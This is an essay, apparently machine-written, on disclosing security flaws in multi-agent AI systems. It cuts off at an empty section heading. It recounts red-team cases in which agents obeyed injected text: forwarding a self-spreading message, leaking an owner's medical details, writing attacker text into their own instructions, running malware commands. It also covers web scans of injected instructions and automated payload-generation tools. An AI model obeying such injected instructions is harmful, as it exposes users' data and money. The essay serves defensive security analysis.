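# Deciding how much to publish about security flaws in deployed multi-agent AI systems

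## What is disclosed, and who is affected

Vulnerability disclosure means telling other people about a security flaw in a system that is already in use. The person who finds the flaw can tell the maker, everyone or no one, and can share anything from a one-sentence warning to a working attack. People in computer security have argued about that choice for more than thirty years, and they now argue about it for multi-agent systems too. In these systems, several AI agents, each a language model with tools and often a memory, exchange messages or share files and channels. The agents act for people and companies, with access to their data and sometimes their money, and an outsider who can subvert one agent may be able to reach the rest.

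### How a message travels from agent to agent

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) defines a multi-agent system as a network of two or more autonomous agents that make their own decisions, may hold information the others lack, and interact either directly or by changing an environment they share. Two agents that edit the same document therefore form a multi-agent system even if they never message each other. The definition also covers a closed team of agents built for a single job and an open network where agents with different owners pursue competing aims. Older distributed software mostly passes data through rigid interfaces, where every field has a fixed meaning. Agents often communicate in free-form text instead, which lets them handle tasks nobody planned for but also creates opportunities for attackers.

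The basic attack is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where an agent will read it and writes it so that the agent treats it as an instruction. It works because a language model receives the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent has fetched, such as a web page or an email, as one sequence of text. Markers separate the parts, and developers train models to give the operator's part priority, but no mechanism inside the model enforces the boundary in the way a well-built database keeps commands apart from stored data. Which passage the model follows depends on its training and on the text itself, so a fetched page can sometimes override the user's request. Security researchers call the attack indirect when the hostile text arrives through another part of the system and the attacker never addresses the agent.

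This creates a large attack surface, the set of points where an outsider can influence a system. An agent that reads mail and browses the web is exposed to every message and page it opens and, in a network, to the output of its peers. If one agent follows hostile text, whatever it writes next becomes input for a second agent. If the text includes an instruction to forward it, the second agent receives it from a peer rather than a stranger. The attacker has not broken any software in the ordinary sense, because the owners deployed the agents to read, act and send messages. Schroeder de Witt concludes that securing each agent separately cannot be enough, because some threats arise only when agents interact.

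### Microsoft Research's test of a live network

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes test attacks on a live internal platform where more than 100 agents acted on behalf of human owners. The agents ran on several OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class variants), and a timer activated each one every few minutes, so they kept working without anyone prompting them. They posted in a forum, sent direct messages, paid each other and traded in a marketplace, and they had already been conversing for weeks when the tests began. The platform had basic guardrails: a reputation score that restricted some tools for low-rated agents, a 30-minute wait between posts, and limits on tool use.

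The team found four risks that appear only at the network level, the first of which it named propagation. The attacker sent one message to one agent, and all six agents in the test group disclosed private data, picked a next recipient and passed the message on. After six hops it returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes. No agent broke the chain, which ended when the agents reached their action limits. By then the message had used more than 100 model calls, billed to the victims' owners.

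The second was amplification. The team manipulated one agent into posting a false accusation against another and nudged a few others to support it. The thread drew 299 comments from 42 agents. The accusing agent wrote 108 of the comments, and other agents added invented evidence. One agent that objected received more downvotes than upvotes. The accusing agent's owner had neither written nor approved the post, and nothing in the post linked it to the attacker.

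In the test of what Microsoft Research calls trust capture, the attacker controlled three accounts that backed up one another's claims about a nonexistent audit, so any agent that tried to check the story was asking the attacker. Many agents complied, and one ran a function that wrote the attacker's text into its own standing instructions. The last risk, invisibility, appeared when the attacker used an uninvolved agent as a go-between. That agent rephrased the request in its own friendly words, and over five messages the target disclosed its owner's medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact. Only someone tracing messages across the whole platform could have seen where the request came from.

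A few agents instead encouraged caution. One began posting regular warnings about suspicious content, though its instructions had only a generic line about protecting its owner's private data. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post, and other agents later echoed its language when refusing attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research treats this as an early sign and defence as an open problem, which seems right. The manifesto spread much as the false accusation had, through a popular post that other agents picked up, so an attacker could presumably reverse the norm the same way.

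It is also unclear whether other networks behave like this one. Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* covers Moltbook, a public social network for agents, where a researcher found that votes and comments did not affect the agents at all. The Microsoft team also reports single episodes, mostly without rates, and its worm test covered six agents out of more than a hundred. The study shows that these failures occur on a running network with ordinary guardrails, but not how often they occur or on which designs.

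Microsoft's researchers tested a sandboxed platform run by their own company, so they could attack it with permission and report their findings directly to the operator. A researcher who finds the same behaviour in somebody else's network has to decide whom to tell.

### The locksmiths' version of the problem

Deciding how much to publish is hard because the research is dual-use. If a flaw is described precisely enough for operators to test their own networks for it, attackers can usually use the same description to try to exploit it in other networks.

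People in Victorian London debated whether to disclose flaws in locks. Around the time of the Great Exhibition of 1851, Alfred Hobbs, an American lock-maker's agent, picked two locks that the public had thought unpickable, one of them made by the firm of Bramah. The Spectator's *Society of Arts* records that when Hobbs came to the Bramah lock in a lecture in January 1852, the chairman asked the audience whether Hobbs should explain the method "as a matter of policy". The audience wanted to hear it. Tomlinson (1853) defended such openness in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*, arguing that thieves already know more about picking locks than any book could teach them, so silence mainly keeps honest owners ignorant.

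Tomlinson's argument depends on thieves already knowing how to pick the locks, which is more plausible for some locks than for others. The Bramah lock had stood in a shop window for decades beside an offer of two hundred guineas to anyone who could make a tool to open it. Thieves have reasons not to claim prizes, but the unclaimed money still suggests that the method for picking this lock was not common knowledge among them.

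### Secrecy, full disclosure and coordinated disclosure

The earlier dispute over publishing flaws carried over into software security, where three practices developed. Under secrecy, the finder reports the flaw to the vendor or an incident-response team, and the public learns little more than that a patch exists, if one is released. Full disclosure means publishing all details immediately. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it, and it is made public after a fix or on an agreed date.

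Researchers used to keep security flaws secret, and *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (Schneier, 2007) explains why they stopped. A flaw mostly hurts the vendor's customers, so the vendor has little reason to spend money fixing it while the public doesn't know about it. In Schneier's account, companies ignored private reports and sometimes threatened the people who sent them. They dismissed flaws announced without details as theoretical, and began to patch once researchers published complete details. Schneier is an advocate of full disclosure and offers a sequence of events rather than data, but later experience with deadlines supports his point about incentives.

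The main venue for full disclosure was Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in November 1993. *Wearing Many Hats* (Goerzen and Coleman, 2022) describes how hackers in the 1990s used open publication to establish themselves as legitimate security experts.

Rauch (1999), in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*, defended Bugtraq, the list his own company maintained. He argued that quiet reporting depends on two assumptions. The first is that the honest reporter found the flaw first, although attackers may have known about it for months or years. The second is that the flaw stays secret until the patch arrives, although exploits had repeatedly surfaced in the meantime. He conceded that full disclosure puts dangerous code into careless hands, and that nobody can say what would have happened to a given flaw without publication. Even Bugtraq encouraged posters to notify the vendor first, and many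 did.

The compromise took shape between 2000 and 2002. According to Duo Security's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*, RFPolicy, a set of guidelines that a hacker known as "rain forest puppy" posted to Bugtraq, gave vendors five working days to respond to a report but did not require a fix in that time. In October 2000 the CERT Coordination Center, which receives reports and forwards them to vendors, went further. Its policy was to publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed, though it could publish earlier or later in some cases (CERT/CC, 2000). It would not distribute exploits, because in its experience they harmed far more people than they helped. ZDNet UK's *CERT to disclose software flaws* (2000) suggested that the change might end a fight that had lasted more than a decade.

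The dispute continued in 2001, when Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response center, called the publication of flaws "information anarchy". Schneier (2001), in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, treated the charge as part of a campaign to restrict such information. The following year Christey and Wysopal (2002), in *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, tried to make the compromise an internet standard. Their draft set 30 days between notice and release and let researchers publish if the vendor did not respond properly. Christey (2002), in *Re: it's all about timing*, admitted that he knew of no good statistics on how long vendors needed.

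Google's Project Zero, a team that has looked for flaws in widely used software since 2014, gives vendors 90 days to fix the flaws it reports. Before setting this deadline, its researchers had spent over a decade letting vendors choose when to disclose a flaw, the arrangement for which Google Project Zero (2019) reserves the term "coordinated vulnerability disclosure". Many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Delay would do little harm if only the finder and the vendor knew of a flaw, but the team saw growing evidence that attackers find or buy the same ones, so it set a limit. If the vendor releases a fix in time, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days later. Otherwise it publishes them at the deadline, or up to 14 days afterward if a fix is nearly ready. The limit is seven days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

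By July 2025, Google's Project Zero had counted 2,131 flaws under its 90-day rule and had published 95 of them without a patch, so vendors had met the deadline in 95.5% of cases. This is Google's own figure, and it probably overstates how well the deadline works. Project Zero is famous, and it acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over those that carry no deadline. A doctoral student reporting a flaw to the same vendors should expect them to meet the deadline less often.

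A patch released on time may still not protect anyone. Willis (2025) points to the gap between the company that repairs a component and the companies that build it into their products, because users are safe only once they install the repaired product. Since July 2025, Project Zero has therefore been trying out a policy of publicly announcing that a report exists about a week after making it, without giving technical details.

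### The parties and what each can change

A flaw in a multi-agent system concerns at least six parties besides the finder, and each controls a different part of the fix. The older debate about disclosure usually focused on two parties, the finder and the vendor.

| Party | What it can change | What lies outside its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider, which trains the model and sells access to it | Training, so that the model treats messages from other agents as untrusted; filters; access for abusive accounts | The tools and data that an operator connects |
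| Framework maintainer, who writes the software that turns a model into an agent | Default permissions; how outside text reaches the model; whether an agent may rewrite its own instructions | Installations that nobody updates |
| Operator, who runs the agents or the platform where they meet | Permissions, rate limits, limits on forwarding, quarantine, message logs | The model's behaviour |
| Add-on marketplace, which distributes extensions for agents | Review of submissions; removal of a listing; warnings to those who installed it | Copies already installed, in many cases |
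| Users, for whom the agents act | Which accounts and data they entrust to an agent | Traffic between agents, which they seldom see |
| Third parties whose agents the attack reaches | The settings of their own agents | The network from which the attack came |

Third parties are the easiest affected group to forget. According to Science News, many agents on Moltbook had the task of scamming or hacking other agents. The owner of an agent on such a network may have no contract with the operator and no address a researcher could write to.

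In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 channels for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. They found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. The finder therefore has to notify each party separately. One provider's model may also be used in many products, so if a report names only the model, the recipient may not be able to tell where the flaw is.

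### A bug in one product and a weakness many products share

Longpre and colleagues define a flaw broadly, as any conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of a stated or implied safety or security policy. The definition covers two situations that call for different handling. A product bug is a mistake in one vendor's code or configuration. The vendor can ship a fix, and a disclosure deadline gives it a reason to hurry. A design weakness is a property that many products share because their makers built them on the same principle. No single vendor can remove it, so a deadline may pass without anyone having been able to meet it.

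The Microsoft tests include both a design weakness and a likely product bug. The design weakness is that agents act on text from their peers, which happens to some degree wherever language models read each other's output. The function that let one agent write a stranger's text into its own instructions looks more like a product bug, because its maintainer could restrict it. A practical way to tell the two apart is to ask whether one change by one company would stop the attack everywhere. Many findings include both kinds of flaw, so the researcher has two things to disclose, possibly on two schedules.

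Earlier disclosure policies allowed some extra time for flaws that were harder to fix. CERT/CC planned to extend its 45-day deadline when a fix required changes to a standard or to core components of an operating system. Google Project Zero extended its deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases, and the longest extension, to 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, which were design flaws in processors from several makers. A handful of companies could ship partial fixes for those flaws. For prompt injection between agents, the people who can act soonest are often the thousands of operators, and a researcher can hardly reach them except by publishing.

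A researcher with such a finding faces five decisions, roughly in this order, and the ethics statement of the eventual paper has to justify them:

1. How much can attackers already do without the paper?
2. Does publication help defenders more than it helps attackers?
3. Who should hear about the flaw privately, and how long should they have before the public does?
4. How much technical detail should the published version contain?
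5. Which defences can the paper recommend with good reason to think that they hold?

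## What an attacker can already do without the paper

Two recent papers on attacks against AI agents deal with the first of these decisions in a sentence or two of their ethics discussions. Attackers can largely do this already, their authors reason, so publication changes little. This is the open-exposure argument, and Tomlinson's defence of publishing lock-picking methods took much the same form. Applied to a multi-agent system, it has three premises and a conclusion:

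1. The attack needs only the ability to place text that the agents read.
2. Very many people have that ability.
3. The general technique is already public.
4. Therefore, publishing the attack adds little to what attackers can do.

Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, tested how well email agents recognise phishing under different standing instructions from their operators. Some instructions told the agent to rely mainly on whether the sender's address and the link in the message share a domain. Litvak writes that an attacker can make the two match by registering a domain, for about $10 a year, and that this technique "is likely already known to sophisticated threat actors". The study covers ordinary phishing of a single agent, with no injected instructions, but the same kind of argument can be made about flaws in multi-agent systems.

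The ethics section gives no example of an attacker doing this to an email agent, and the test emails don't settle whether attackers do. Litvak describes them in one place as synthetic, with real malicious links inside messages that a language model wrote and sender addresses that the study constructed, but elsewhere calls the ten hardest ones real phishing emails. If they are real, attackers already match their domains in practice. If the study constructed the sender addresses, the match is its own work and isn't evidence about attackers. Litvak also claims to be the first to identify the weakness in instructions of this kind. Criminals don't publish, so they may have known the trick before researchers did, but the claim makes it harder to accept without evidence that the weakness was "already known".

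In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) built their own agents on 18 language models and tried to make the agents install malware. Seventeen models complied with at least one version of the request when it came directly from the user, 15 when it was in a document the agent had retrieved, and all 18 when another agent passed it on. The researchers concede that criminals could misuse the techniques but call the attack vectors "not novel in isolation", because the attacks combine known methods in a new setting. Earlier work supports the third premise in this case. Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in 2023, and Lee and Tiwari showed in 2024 that injected text can copy itself from one agent to the next.

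### Access, idea, payload and automation

The argument is easier to test if we split an attacker's capability into four parts. Access is the ability to put text where the agents will read it. The idea is knowing which weakness to target, for example that agents tend to trust their peers. A reliable payload is text that exploits the weakness on the target systems often enough to be worth sending. Automation at scale is the ability to attack many systems, or adapt to changes in one, without doing the work by hand each time.

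Open access proves only that attackers have the first of the four parts of a successful attack. The argument seems to prove more because it uses "attack" in two senses. Its first premise is true of attempts, which anyone with access can make, but its conclusion is about successful attacks, which also depend on the other three parts. Suppose an attacker can reach 10,000 agents. A text that one agent in 200 follows would succeed 50 times, while a better text that every second agent follows would succeed 5,000 times. The attacker has the same access in both cases, so a paper that supplied the better text would account for the increase.

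Even the premise about access is true of only some systems. An agent that browses the web routinely reads pages written by strangers. But a closed team of agents that works only on a company's own records may read nothing from outside, so an attacker would first have to get a document into those records. Lupinacci and colleagues assume that the attacker can insert text into part of the agent's document collection, which is reasonable for a collection drawn from public sources but much less so for a private archive.

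An attacker who can reach the first agent may also be unable to reach the one that matters. When Lupinacci and colleagues gave the second agent in a chain only a narrow network-testing tool, none of the three models they tried ran the attacker's command, because each took the one piece of information the tool needed and dropped the rest. With a more flexible tool, all three ran it. A researcher who relies on open access should therefore say which text reaches which agent, and what that agent can do with it.

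### Injected instructions on the live web

If attackers already have all four parts, we should expect some to be using them. Two groups published measurements in 2026, both based on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 archive, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. After removing tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discuss the subject, they confirmed 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Searches of two indexes of internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387. Most were invisible to human visitors. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, about two-thirds already had an injection then.

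Few of these instructions resemble the attacks that security papers describe. Some had several aims, so the categories overlap:

| Aim of the injected text | Instances |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce garbage | 8,894 |
| Protect content or personal data from automated reuse | 4,093 |
| Detect whether a visitor is a bot | 3,096 |
| Override the task, with no clear further purpose | 2,632 |
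| Promote a product, source, review or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Steal data or reveal hidden instructions | 13 |

The sites' own operators placed 80.6% of the instances of the text in Common Crawl. Third parties who supplied content such as job advertisements placed another 17.6%, and users posting comments or similar material placed only 1.8%. Strangers can leave hostile comments on other people's pages, which is the case the open-exposure argument often brings to mind, but they rarely did so in this sample. Someone who wants to reach browsing agents can simply put up a website.

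Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions work. They sampled 100 distinct instructions, gave the pages containing them to 13 models in four formats and asked for a summary each time. Closed commercial models followed the injected text in 5 of 800 runs, or 0.6%. Small open models followed it most often, in 8% of runs when the researchers stripped the page to plain text. In six cases a model recognised the injection and complied anyway. The models had no tools, so the experiment measured whether the text changes a summary, not whether it can make an agent send money or files.

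Google (2026), in *AI threats in the wild*, searched several monthly versions of the same archive for known phrases, had its Gemini model classify the matches and reviewed the results by hand. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute counts, so the increase could be a small number of pages. The team found few attempts at data theft, most of them crude, and no significant use of the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025. It concluded that attackers had not yet used this research at scale, but it expected attempts to become more numerous and sophisticated as agents become more valuable targets and attackers automate their operations.

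Both scans undercount. They cover little social media, miss private channels such as email, and cannot detect a site that shows hostile text only to AI agents. They also searched for wording that researchers already knew about, so they would miss a capable attacker who wrote an original text. This search method may also partly explain why 54 templates account for 95% of the instances Khodayari and colleagues found. Khodayari and colleagues also cite a Palo Alto Networks report of disguised injections in data the company collects from the internet. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint published evidence of live attacks in the same week as Google.

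Given those limits, the measurements support the first and third parts of the argument better than its conclusion. People do place instructions for AI systems on the web, and the basic technique is so widely known that site owners use it to keep scrapers away. But these instructions mostly fail against the better models, so it would be wrong to assume that everyone with access also has a reliable payload.

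Google's observation about published prompts can be used to argue for or against releasing a payload. A researcher who wants to release one can point out that attackers seem to have ignored those already available, so one more would add little. An opponent can reply that a convenient release would help precisely the attackers who aren't using good payloads yet. The scan doesn't settle the disagreement because it doesn't show why attackers held back. They may have lacked the skill, found too few agents worth attacking, or worked in places the archive doesn't cover. If worthwhile targets were scarce, a payload published today could be used later, as more companies connect agents to their accounts.

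### How far the idea is from a working payload

The results from Lupinacci and colleagues show how much an attack's success can depend on its wording. They tried six versions of their malicious text, combining two ways of persuading the model with three ways of packaging the command. All six targeted the same weakness, but when one agent passed the text to another, the least effective version worked on about half of the 18 models and the most effective worked on all of them. Each model apparently faced each version only once, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap is large. A reader who learns only that agents trust their peers would still have to find out which version to send.

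Defenders of the open-exposure argument can reply that one of only six handwritten versions worked on every model, without being tailored to any of them. If a competent person can get from the idea to a payload in an afternoon, withholding the payload protects users for only that long. This reply is probably right for the models and agents in that experiment, which date from July 2025.

The argument that attackers can find these flaws without the paper is less convincing for live systems. Lupinacci and colleagues could see whether each attempt had worked, while an outsider who emails a company's agent may hear nothing back. Success also depends on the operator's settings. In Litvak's tests, one model let through under 1% of phishing emails with one set of standing instructions and 97% with another. Outsiders normally can't see which instructions an operator uses, so they have to guess, and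 many wrong guesses may attract attention.

The difficulty of turning an idea into a working payload varies from finding to finding, and the researcher who made the payload is well placed to estimate it. The researcher can record how many attempts it took, how long they lasted and what inside knowledge they required. A better check is to give a colleague who hasn't seen the payload the draft's general description and access to a test copy of the system. If the colleague has a working attack by the evening, publishing the exact wording would help attackers little, but if there is still none after three weeks, the wording is most of what they lack. One colleague is a tiny sample, and usually more skilled than the typical criminal, but the result is still better evidence than an assertion that the attack is "likely already known".

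Litvak's sentence is only about sophisticated threat actors, and it may be entirely true of them. But people who could never have written the payload can still copy it, and publication may give them everything they need except access. An ethics statement that considers only the most capable attackers leaves out the group that gains most from publication.

### One finding, item by item

The parts of a single paper can differ in how much they help an attacker. Suppose a company runs two agents. One summarises suppliers' emails, and the other approves payments based on the summaries. A researcher working on a test copy finds that an outside email can, through its summary, lead the second agent to approve an invoice it should have refused. The draft paper contains six items.

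| Item in the draft | Part it supplies | What it adds for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The finding that the payment agent acts on requests hidden in another agent's summary | Idea | Little, because earlier papers describe the same class of weakness |
| The route from the supplier mailbox to the payment agent | Access | Little if the product's manual explains it, more if outsiders could not have known |
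| Success rates for each model and configuration | Part of a payload | A guide to which targets are worth the effort |
| The exact email that worked in 45 of 50 trials | Reliable payload | All the trial and error, until the product changes |
| A program that rewrites the email until a given network complies | Reliable payload and automation | New payloads, including for networks the researcher never tested |
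| A script that repeats the test against a list of networks | Automation | Many attempts for the effort of one |

The public literature already covers the first row, and the open-exposure argument is relevant to the second because anyone can send a supplier email. Neither fact is relevant to the last four rows, yet the ethics statement would use a sentence such as "anyone who can email the company can already do this" as if it justified all six.

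Success rates are the hardest item to classify as safe or risky to publish. They contain no attack text, and operators need them to judge their own exposure. But if the paper reports that one configuration fails nine times in ten and another almost never, an attacker knows which one to target first. How much this helps the attacker depends on whether outsiders can tell which configuration a company runs.

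### Why a tool differs from a description

The open-exposure argument is strong for some weaknesses. Attackers would learn little from a paper reporting that agents follow instructions relayed by their peers, because they can read this in half a dozen places and could easily infer it from the fact that agents obey text. Keeping the finding secret would mostly keep it from operators, who have less reason than attackers to follow this research.

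Publishing an optimised payload, however, saves an attacker work. The researcher has already tried many versions and kept the one that succeeds most often, so anyone can copy it and use it without repeating those trials. The payload may stop working when providers retrain their models or operators change their instructions. Wording that succeeded against the models of July 2025 may fail against this year's.

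An attacker benefits for longer from a tool that finds flaws automatically. Lupinacci and colleagues describe one such tool, AgentVigil, which its makers designed for security testing and evaluated on two public test suites. It generates candidate injections, keeps those that come closest to succeeding and varies them further, all without knowledge of the model's internals. Defenders can run such a tool before each release, but an attacker can also use it to look for a new payload when a provider blocks one. This concern remains even though anyone can send text to an agent, because the tool adds reliable payloads and automation.

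Published research partly reflects the distinction between describing an attack and releasing the material used to carry it out. Litvak releases the dataset of test emails but withholds the templates for generating phishing messages, while arguing that the messages are no more persuasive than what ordinary AI tools can write. Withholding the templates would serve no purpose if attackers already had everything they needed. Lupinacci and colleagues publish both the wordings they tested and a research repository. Their remark that the attack vectors are not novel justifies describing the vectors, but publishing the wordings needs a separate justification, for instance that other researchers must be able to reproduce the experiment.

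### The claim that others will find the flaw anyway

A related argument is that even if attackers don't know about the flaw yet, they soon will, with or without the paper. Researchers have measured something close to this in ordinary software, mainly to help decide whether governments should report the flaws they discover or keep them for spying. Their results conflict and are nearly a decade old.

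In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) collected more than 2,600 flaws in widely used software and counted how often two independent parties had reported the same one. The rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android, where the data covered only 2016 and 2017. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the repeat reports came within a month of the first. They cite an earlier study by Ozment that found a rate of just under 8% in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004.

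A RAND Corporation study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, also from 2017, suggested the opposite. It examined a collection of exploits for flaws that were secret when the collection's owners obtained them. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the chance that someone else would independently find such a flaw was 5.7% within a year and under 1% within 90 days. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years before its flaw became public.

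The two studies' results seem far apart. If 10.8% of Chrome flaws were found a second time, and more than 60% of those were found again within a month, then over 6% of all the flaws were found again within a month. RAND's figure for three months is less than a sixth of this. There are several reasons for the gap.

The two studies sampled different kinds of flaws. Herr and colleagues used flaws reported to the makers of popular products, whose code many professionals and automated tools search at the same time. RAND's flaws came from a group that had reason to collect ones others would miss. Most flaws in the first sample were therefore probably easy to find, while most of RAND's were probably hard to find.

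The two studies also counted different events. Herr and colleagues counted a second report of the same flaw. Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* defines the collision rate as the percentage of flaws that others independently discover and disclose in a given period, so it counts only flaws that became public. That rate depends heavily on the length of the period, so people can cite the same study for 6% or 40%. At a steady 5.7% a year, others will have found and disclosed a share of 1 − 0.943ⁿ after n years, or about 34% after seven years. The Intercept (2017) gives 40% for RAND's whole collection, which spanned 14 years.

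Researchers also had trouble deciding what counts as a separate discovery. Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged two mistakes shortly after publishing the first version of *What You See Is What You Get*. Some of the duplicates in Chrome's records were automatic entries from Google's own testing system or repeated reports by one person. After checking the records by hand, they lowered their rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points.

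Both studies also leave out secret discoveries, which matter most here. According to The Intercept, Jason Healey of Columbia University objected that RAND could count only flaws that became public, while critics worry about those that criminals or other governments find and keep to themselves. The objection applies equally to reports sent to vendors. Herr and colleagues mention one piece of evidence about secret discoveries, a leak of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. One of the five serious flaws in the leak had already been used in someone else's attacks. They warn against reading much into that 20%, since nobody knows what share of the agency's stock had leaked.

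None of these rates carries over directly to multi-agent systems, where it is often unclear what counts as the same flaw. If the flaw is that agents trust their peers, others have already found it several times. If it is a specific wording that gets past one company's payment agent, nobody else may ever find that wording, though they might well find another that works. Researchers would most like to rely on the prediction that others will find the flaw when they are deciding whether to publish a specific payload, but that is where the prediction is least certain. It is safest for the general weakness, where publication adds little anyway.

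Publishing a flaw can still do harm even if the rediscovery rate is high. A second group that finds the flaw has a reason to keep it secret so that it stays useful, whereas publication tells everyone at once. Publication can also make an attack appear sooner. If the attack would otherwise have appeared in two years, operators lose two years in which they could have changed their systems. A high rediscovery rate is a reason to quickly tell the people who can limit the damage, since they may have less time than the researcher thinks.

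### Harmless publication and the duty to warn

Researchers who use the open-exposure argument often conclude from it both that publication is harmless and that users deserve a warning. Litvak does this in consecutive sentences, stating first that the study documents the mechanism without enabling it, and then that disclosure helps organisations test their agents and avoid relying on a single sign of phishing.

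The second conclusion is much easier to support because it requires no assumptions about payloads or automation. If strangers can place text before an agent and the technique is public, the agent's owner is already at risk, whether or not the paper is published. Most owners don't read security research and may have connected the agent to their email and bank account without knowing about the risk, which is a reason to tell them. For publication to be harmless, the paper must also not give attackers any part of the attack they lacked.

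A paper's potential for harm is separate from its value as a warning. A paper with a new and reliable payload may do some harm while still containing a warning that users badly need, and one about a well-known weakness in a discontinued product may be harmless but warn nobody of anything that matters. A reviewer can therefore agree that users need a warning without agreeing to release the payload.

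Researchers can't realistically wait until prompt injection is no longer a danger before warning users about it. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that it is not a problem one "solves" before moving on. A researcher can hold back a warning about an ordinary bug for a few months and issue it with the patch, but doing the same for prompt injection would leave users making decisions about their agents for years without knowing of the risk.

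A warning can also describe the current level of attacks accurately. The scans through February 2026 found many attempts to influence AI systems and very few to steal from them, so telling users that the web is full of working attacks on their agents would be misleading. The owner of the payment agent in the earlier example needs to know that outside text can reach the agent through the summaries, that a false invoice could get through, and that a person should approve payments until the company has changed the design. The email that worked in 45 of 50 trials would not help the owner decide whether to require that approval.

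## Weighing help to defenders against help to attackers

A paper can give attackers something they lacked and still reduce harm, if it leads enough operators to protect themselves in time. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire compared how much a disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Open-source programmers expect publication to help defenders a great deal and attackers very little, while an army expects the opposite if it publishes its defences. For information that would help both sides a great deal, Swire described a middle course of sharing it with selected defenders.

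### Shevlane and Dafoe's five factors

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, applied this kind of reasoning to AI research. In 2019 OpenAI had withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that writes text, for fear of misuse, and AI researchers disagreed about whether that made sense. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether publishing a piece of research leads to more misuse or less, and named five factors that determine the answer. The table applies these factors to the earlier example of payment agents, where an outside email could get a false invoice approved.

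| Factor | Question | The payment agents |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual possession | Would attackers get the knowledge anyway? | Probably yes for the general weakness, less likely for the exact email |
| Capacity to absorb and apply it | Can attackers understand the publication and use it? | Anyone can copy an email, but fewer people can build a tool from a description |
| Resources for finding a solution | How many more people would work on a fix? | The product's engineers, and researchers who study similar systems |
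| Availability of a solution | Does a good defence exist? | A person can approve payments, but no training reliably stops a model from following hidden text |
| Cost of spreading the solution | How hard is it to get the defence to everyone affected? | Low if one vendor hosts the product, high if every customer configures its own copy |

Shevlane and Dafoe think disclosing flaws in ordinary software often helps defenders more than attackers, because a vendor that learns of a bug can usually write a patch that users can easily install. They warn AI researchers against assuming the same about AI, a field that had borrowed its ideas about disclosure from computer security.

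Shevlane and Dafoe's paper is about the use of AI against people and institutions. A scammer who clones a voice, for example, exploits the listener's trust in that voice, and no vendor can send listeners an update. The weakness is in a social system, which changes slowly and which nobody is in charge of repairing. People sometimes cite the paper for the claim that flaws in AI systems are harder to patch than flaws in software, but it doesn't argue that.

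Multi-agent systems fall between the two cases. A maintainer can patch a product bug as in any other software. A design weakness, such as agents' tendency to believe their peers, is more like the listener's trust. But operators can still limit what a gullible agent is able to do, and no one can do that with a gullible listener. Shevlane and Dafoe's pessimism about patching therefore applies only partly to design weaknesses and hardly at all to product bugs.

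The framework also includes no method for weighing the factors against each other. If attackers probably know the weakness already but only a few operators would respond to a warning, the first is a reason to publish more and the second is a reason to publish less.

### Economic studies of disclosure and patching

In the 2000s several economists tried to model and measure the effects that Schneier and other advocates of full disclosure had claimed from experience. Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu, in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), modelled a public body that decides how long to keep a reported flaw secret and a vendor that then decides when to patch it. Customers bear part of the loss from attacks, so the vendor typically patches later than is best for society. If the public body shortens the secret period, the vendor has more to lose by waiting and patches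 sooner.

Data on real vendors support the model on this point. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Telang and Yubao Yang compared patching times for flaws that were already public and flaws that were still secret. At any given moment, a vendor that hadn't yet patched a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch if the flaw was public.

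Arora, Telang and Xu also considered users who protect themselves without waiting for a patch, for instance by switching off a feature. Most advice to operators of multi-agent systems recommends workarounds like this. In the paper's model, workarounds favour earlier disclosure because some users can act at once. But they can also increase the total loss, since users who can use a workaround may leave the others worse off.

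Attackers respond to patches as well as to announcements. In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Telang found that attacks jumped when a vendor patched a flaw that nobody had published, and then gradually declined. This is probably because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program and see what the vendor repaired. A vendor that quietly fixes an open-source agent framework therefore reveals the flaw to attentive attackers, while operators who see no announcement have little reason to install the fix quickly.

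### Rescorla's doubts

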